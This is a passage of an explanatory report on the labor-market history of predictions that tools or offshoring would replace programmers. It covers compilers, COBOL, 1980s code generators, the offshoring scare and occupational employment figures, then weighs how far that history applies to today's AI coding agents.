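| Average age of the workforce | Fairly early in a growing occupation, otherwise slow. | Often, for example when young people stay in school longer. |
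| Departures of experienced workers | Around the time of automation in Dutch firms. No extra departures from German plants. | Often, since firms also lay people off in recessions. |
| Headcount at established firms | Fairly early. It fell within about four years in industries exposed to computers. | Very often. Older firms lost jobs on balance even while the economy grew. |
| Total employment in the occupation | Late, by about a century in textiles. | Often, because of recessions or imports. |
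| Average pay | Late, and it can rise at first. | Often, because the mix of workers changes. |
| Expert forecasts | Very early, sometimes by decades. | Often. Many occupations with high predicted risk kept growing. |

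## Were earlier warnings about programmers' jobs right?

Since the 1950s, people have wrongly predicted at least four times that a new tool or cheaper workers abroad would take over most programming. Each time, the number of Americans who write software went on to grow. But the number of full-time workers in the occupation that official statistics call "computer programmers" has fallen by about half since 2000.

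### Compilers and COBOL

The first programmers wrote instructions as numeric codes for a particular machine. In the 1950s the computer scientist Grace Hopper and others built compilers, which translate a more readable language into those codes. People called this "automatic programming", and some expected it to end the need for programmers. Haldar writes on a personal website that Hopper's managers and colleagues at first thought the idea crazy and feared that it would make programmers obsolete. The evidence for the warning was that compilers did work people had been doing.

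The warning was right about the task, since hardly anyone writes machine code by hand today. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) reports that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. If customers had wanted no more software than before, a fivefold gain would have eliminated four out of five programming jobs. Instead, US programming employment rose from almost nothing around 1950 to more than 300,000 jobs in 1980, according to figures from Fortune and from Narayanan and Kapoor.

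Haldar attributes much of this growth to the new languages, which let scientists and engineers write programs for their own problems. But computers were also getting cheaper. Brooks estimates that the performance a dollar could buy rose about a millionfold in 30 years. More computers needed more software, so demand would have grown even if programming had not become easier. The early history therefore does not show that making programming easier is enough to create programming jobs.

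Around 1960, some hoped that COBOL, a business language with commands that resemble English, would let managers and analysts read programs and perhaps write them, so that firms would not need specialists. According to Caimito's *Why We've Tried to Replace Developers Every Decade Since 1969* (2025), a post on a consultant's blog, analysts who tried it found that readable commands did not simplify a system's logic or design. Companies ended up employing COBOL programmers, a new group of specialists.

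### Code generators and Brooks's essay

In the 1980s, software companies sold tools that they said would produce working code from diagrams or short descriptions. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026) reproduces a headline from the Israeli newspaper Maariv of September 4, 1987, which called programming "a profession with no future". The Maariv article quoted a specialist, Ezra Ben-Kochav, who said that programming made up a shrinking share of each system because the new tools required far less professional knowledge.

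A fall in programming's share of system costs is poor evidence that programming employment is shrinking. If that share falls from half to a quarter while total spending on systems triples, spending on programming rises by half (0.25 × 3 = 0.75, compared with 0.5). According to Fortune, programming jobs in the United States more than doubled after 1980, to a peak of over 700,000 in the early 2000s.

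Brooks had explained a year before the headline why such tools would disappoint. He distinguished the essential work of specifying, designing and testing the concepts that make up a program from the accidental work of expressing them in a language that a machine can use. Removing all the accidental work would bring a tenfold gain in productivity only if that work took at least nine-tenths of programmers' time, which Brooks doubted. Work other than coding limits the gain from coding agents in the same way. Brooks saw no single development that would bring a tenfold gain within a decade, and in 1995 he thought the prediction looked safe.

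Brooks also considered the artificial intelligence of the time. He accepted that programs could write other programs in a few areas, such as sorting data. In those areas, a few numbers described the problem, experts knew many ways to solve it, and there were explicit rules for choosing among them. He found it hard to imagine how this would extend to ordinary software.

He expected more from buying software than from generating it, because a program that n customers use multiplies its developers' productivity by n. In 1960 the buyer of a $2 million computer might spend $250,000 on a custom payroll program, an eighth of the machine's price. By 1986 an office computer cost $50,000, so the same program would have cost five times as much as the machine, and firms bought standard packages instead. People who could not program were also using spreadsheets for work that had once required a custom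 COBOL program, so COBOL's promise had partly come true. Programmers' employment still grew.

### The dot-com slump and offshoring

In the early 2000s, the warning came as employment was falling. Technology companies cut back after the dot-com boom, and better communications let US firms send programming to countries such as India. The number of full-time computer programmers fell from 689,000 in 2000 to 492,000 in 2003, a drop of 29 percent, according to FRED. The consulting firm Forrester predicted that the United States would lose 3.4 million service jobs of all kinds to offshoring by 2015.

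*Globalization and Offshoring of Software*, by Aspray, Mayadas and Vardi for a task force of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, estimated that the US was losing about 2 to 3 percent of its information technology jobs to offshoring each year. It warned, however, that almost all such estimates came from consulting firms. It also reported that the US had more of these jobs than at the height of the dot-com boom. IT Jungle's *Monster ACM Report Says Offshoring Ain't So Bad* (2006) gives the count as 3,156,440 in May 2004, 17 percent above 1999 and 5 percent above 2000. Pay had risen about 4 percent a year since 1999, twice the rate of inflation, according to a comment quoted by Salon (2006).

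Whether the field had recovered by 2004 depends on the source. In another official series, the number of full-time employees in computer and mathematical occupations fell from 3.05 million in 2000 to 2.78 million in 2002, and in 2006 it was still 4 percent below its 2000 level, according to FRED. That series comes from a household survey and leaves out part-time workers, while the task force's figure probably comes from employers.

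IT Jungle also notes that employment might have been higher without offshoring. The estimated loss to offshoring, 2 to 3 percent a year, is about as large as the 3-point slowdown that Crane and Soto now find for coders. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, since one counts jobs that moved abroad and the other measures a shortfall against a benchmark. Still, they suggest that a loss of this size can continue for years while total employment grows.

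#### Which jobs could move abroad?

In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007), the economist Alan Blinder tried to estimate how many jobs could move abroad. He and a research assistant rated 817 occupations using O*NET's job descriptions. They asked whether a worker had to be at a particular place in the United States, whether the worker had to be near colleagues, and whether the whole team had to be in the country. Computer programmers and data entry workers scored 100, the highest possible rating. Software engineers scored 74, which put them among the jobs that could move abroad if the whole team moved.

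The two most offshorable groups contained 28.9 million of 130.3 million jobs, or 22 percent. Blinder's upper estimate was 29 percent. Like today's exposure scores, these figures were estimates of how many jobs could be affected, and Blinder expected far fewer to move offshore.

Twelve years later, Ozimek's *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2019) compared Blinder's ratings with job growth in 414 occupations and found no relationship. Working from home had grown most in the occupations Blinder rated most offshorable, which suggests that firms used the same technology to hire remote workers within the United States. According to a press report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019), 15 of 26 "highly offshorable" occupations had added jobs and 11 had cut them, for a total loss of fewer than 200,000 jobs. Ozimek was chief economist at Upwork, which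 profits from remote work, but *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, based on a survey of workers, also found that offshorability had no systematic effect on wages or layoffs.

Blinder rated computer programmers as more vulnerable to offshoring than software developers, the newer title for software engineers, and programmers did fare worse. From 2004 to 2017, the number of full-time programmers fell 18 percent, while the number of developers rose 90 percent. This is weak evidence of offshoring, because automation would also have hurt programmers more than developers, as Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation implied.

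### The decline of the "computer programmer"

The household survey shows how far the two occupations have moved apart.

| Year | Computer programmers | Software developers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 689,000 | 707,000 | 1,396,000 |
| 2003 | 492,000 | 701,000 | 1,193,000 |
| 2015 | 450,000 | 1,287,000 | 1,737,000 |
| 2019 | 425,000 | 1,714,000 | 2,139,000 |

*Full-time US employees. The developer series, from FRED, ends in 2019.*

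Some of the change probably comes from employers relabeling programming jobs as "developer" jobs. But between 2000 and 2019 the number of programmers fell by 264,000, while the number of developers rose by about a million. Even if every lost programming job had been relabeled, that would explain only about a quarter of the growth in developers.

Relabeling cannot explain the fall in programmers up to 2003 either, because giving programmers a new title would not change the combined total for the two occupations. That total fell by 203,000 jobs in those three years, and almost all of the loss was among programmers. Over the next 16 years, the number of programmers fell by only 67,000, and relabeling could account for all of that. Most of the long decline therefore happened suddenly during a slump, and the number of programmers never fully recovered.

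Automation also contributed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says companies continue to automate programming work, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is speeding up a decline that began long before it.

It can be hard to tell whether programmers were replaced or their work changed. Suppose two developers design a system and four programmers write it. Better tools halve the coding, so the system takes four people instead of six. Customers then order 50% more software, which brings the staff back to six, and everyone now both designs and codes. The statistics show four programming jobs lost and four developer jobs gained, although the same six people may still work there. Annual counts cannot show how often this happened, because they do not track people between jobs.

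The same problem affects the latest figures. In a press report summarized in Slashdot's *US Programming Jobs Plunge 27.5% in Two Years*, Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a research center, said the jump in programmers' unemployment looked at least partly like an early effect of AI. The number of full-time programmers fell about 6 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, compared with 0.8 percent a year from 2003 to 2022. But 2022 was an unusually good year, so starting from it makes the change look larger. Measured from 2021, the number fell 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.3 percent a year before that. Programmers' jobs may be disappearing faster because of AI, but the size of the estimated increase depends on the starting year.

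### How far the history applies to agents

None of the four warnings was right about programming employment as a whole. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability from a few cases by adding one success and one failure to the record. By this rule, the chance that the next such warning comes true is (0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or about 17 percent. If the decline of the programmer occupation counts as a success, the chance is 33 percent.

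The calculation assumes that the new case resembles the old ones, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it does. People expected FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, a language for querying databases, to let everyone program. They argue that this never happened because the hard part of programming is judgment. They also expect demand for software to keep growing. Farm employment collapsed because people eat only so much, but the amount of software has grown about a millionfold.

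Agents attempt more of the job than earlier tools did. A compiler needs an exact program, so a person still has to work out every detail. An agent can start from a rough request, then plan, write, test and correct the program. Planning and testing are part of what Brooks called essential work, so his limit on productivity gains no longer applies. Agents also write programs without anyone supplying explicit rules, which Brooks had found hard to imagine.

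Another reason to expect that people will still be needed is Brooks's argument that clients cannot say exactly what they want until they have tried a version of it. Agents can produce each version quickly, but someone still has to use it and decide what is wrong. That person need not be a programmer. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, people outside software jobs succeeded almost as often as people in them. The two groups may have attempted tasks of different difficulty, but COBOL never let business analysts come this close to matching specialists. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that nonprogrammers might take over much of the work, but they expect otherwise.

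Agents also differ from earlier tools in how quickly they are spreading. They went from a small share of OpenRouter's tokens to most of them within a year. If firms adopt agents over a few years rather than decades, programmers could lose work before customers find new uses for cheaper software, even if the eventual outcome resembles the earlier ones.

Official projections assume that the past is a good guide to the future. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of computer programmers to fall 6 percent from 2024 to 2034, while O*NET's *National Employment Trends* shows a projected rise of 16 percent for software developers, from 1.69 million to 1.96 million. The bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026), which runs to 2035, projects growth of 7.3 percent for computer and mathematical occupations and 3.5 percent for all jobs. The bureau warns that its methods are unlikely to give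 reasonable results if technology advances much faster than it has in the past.
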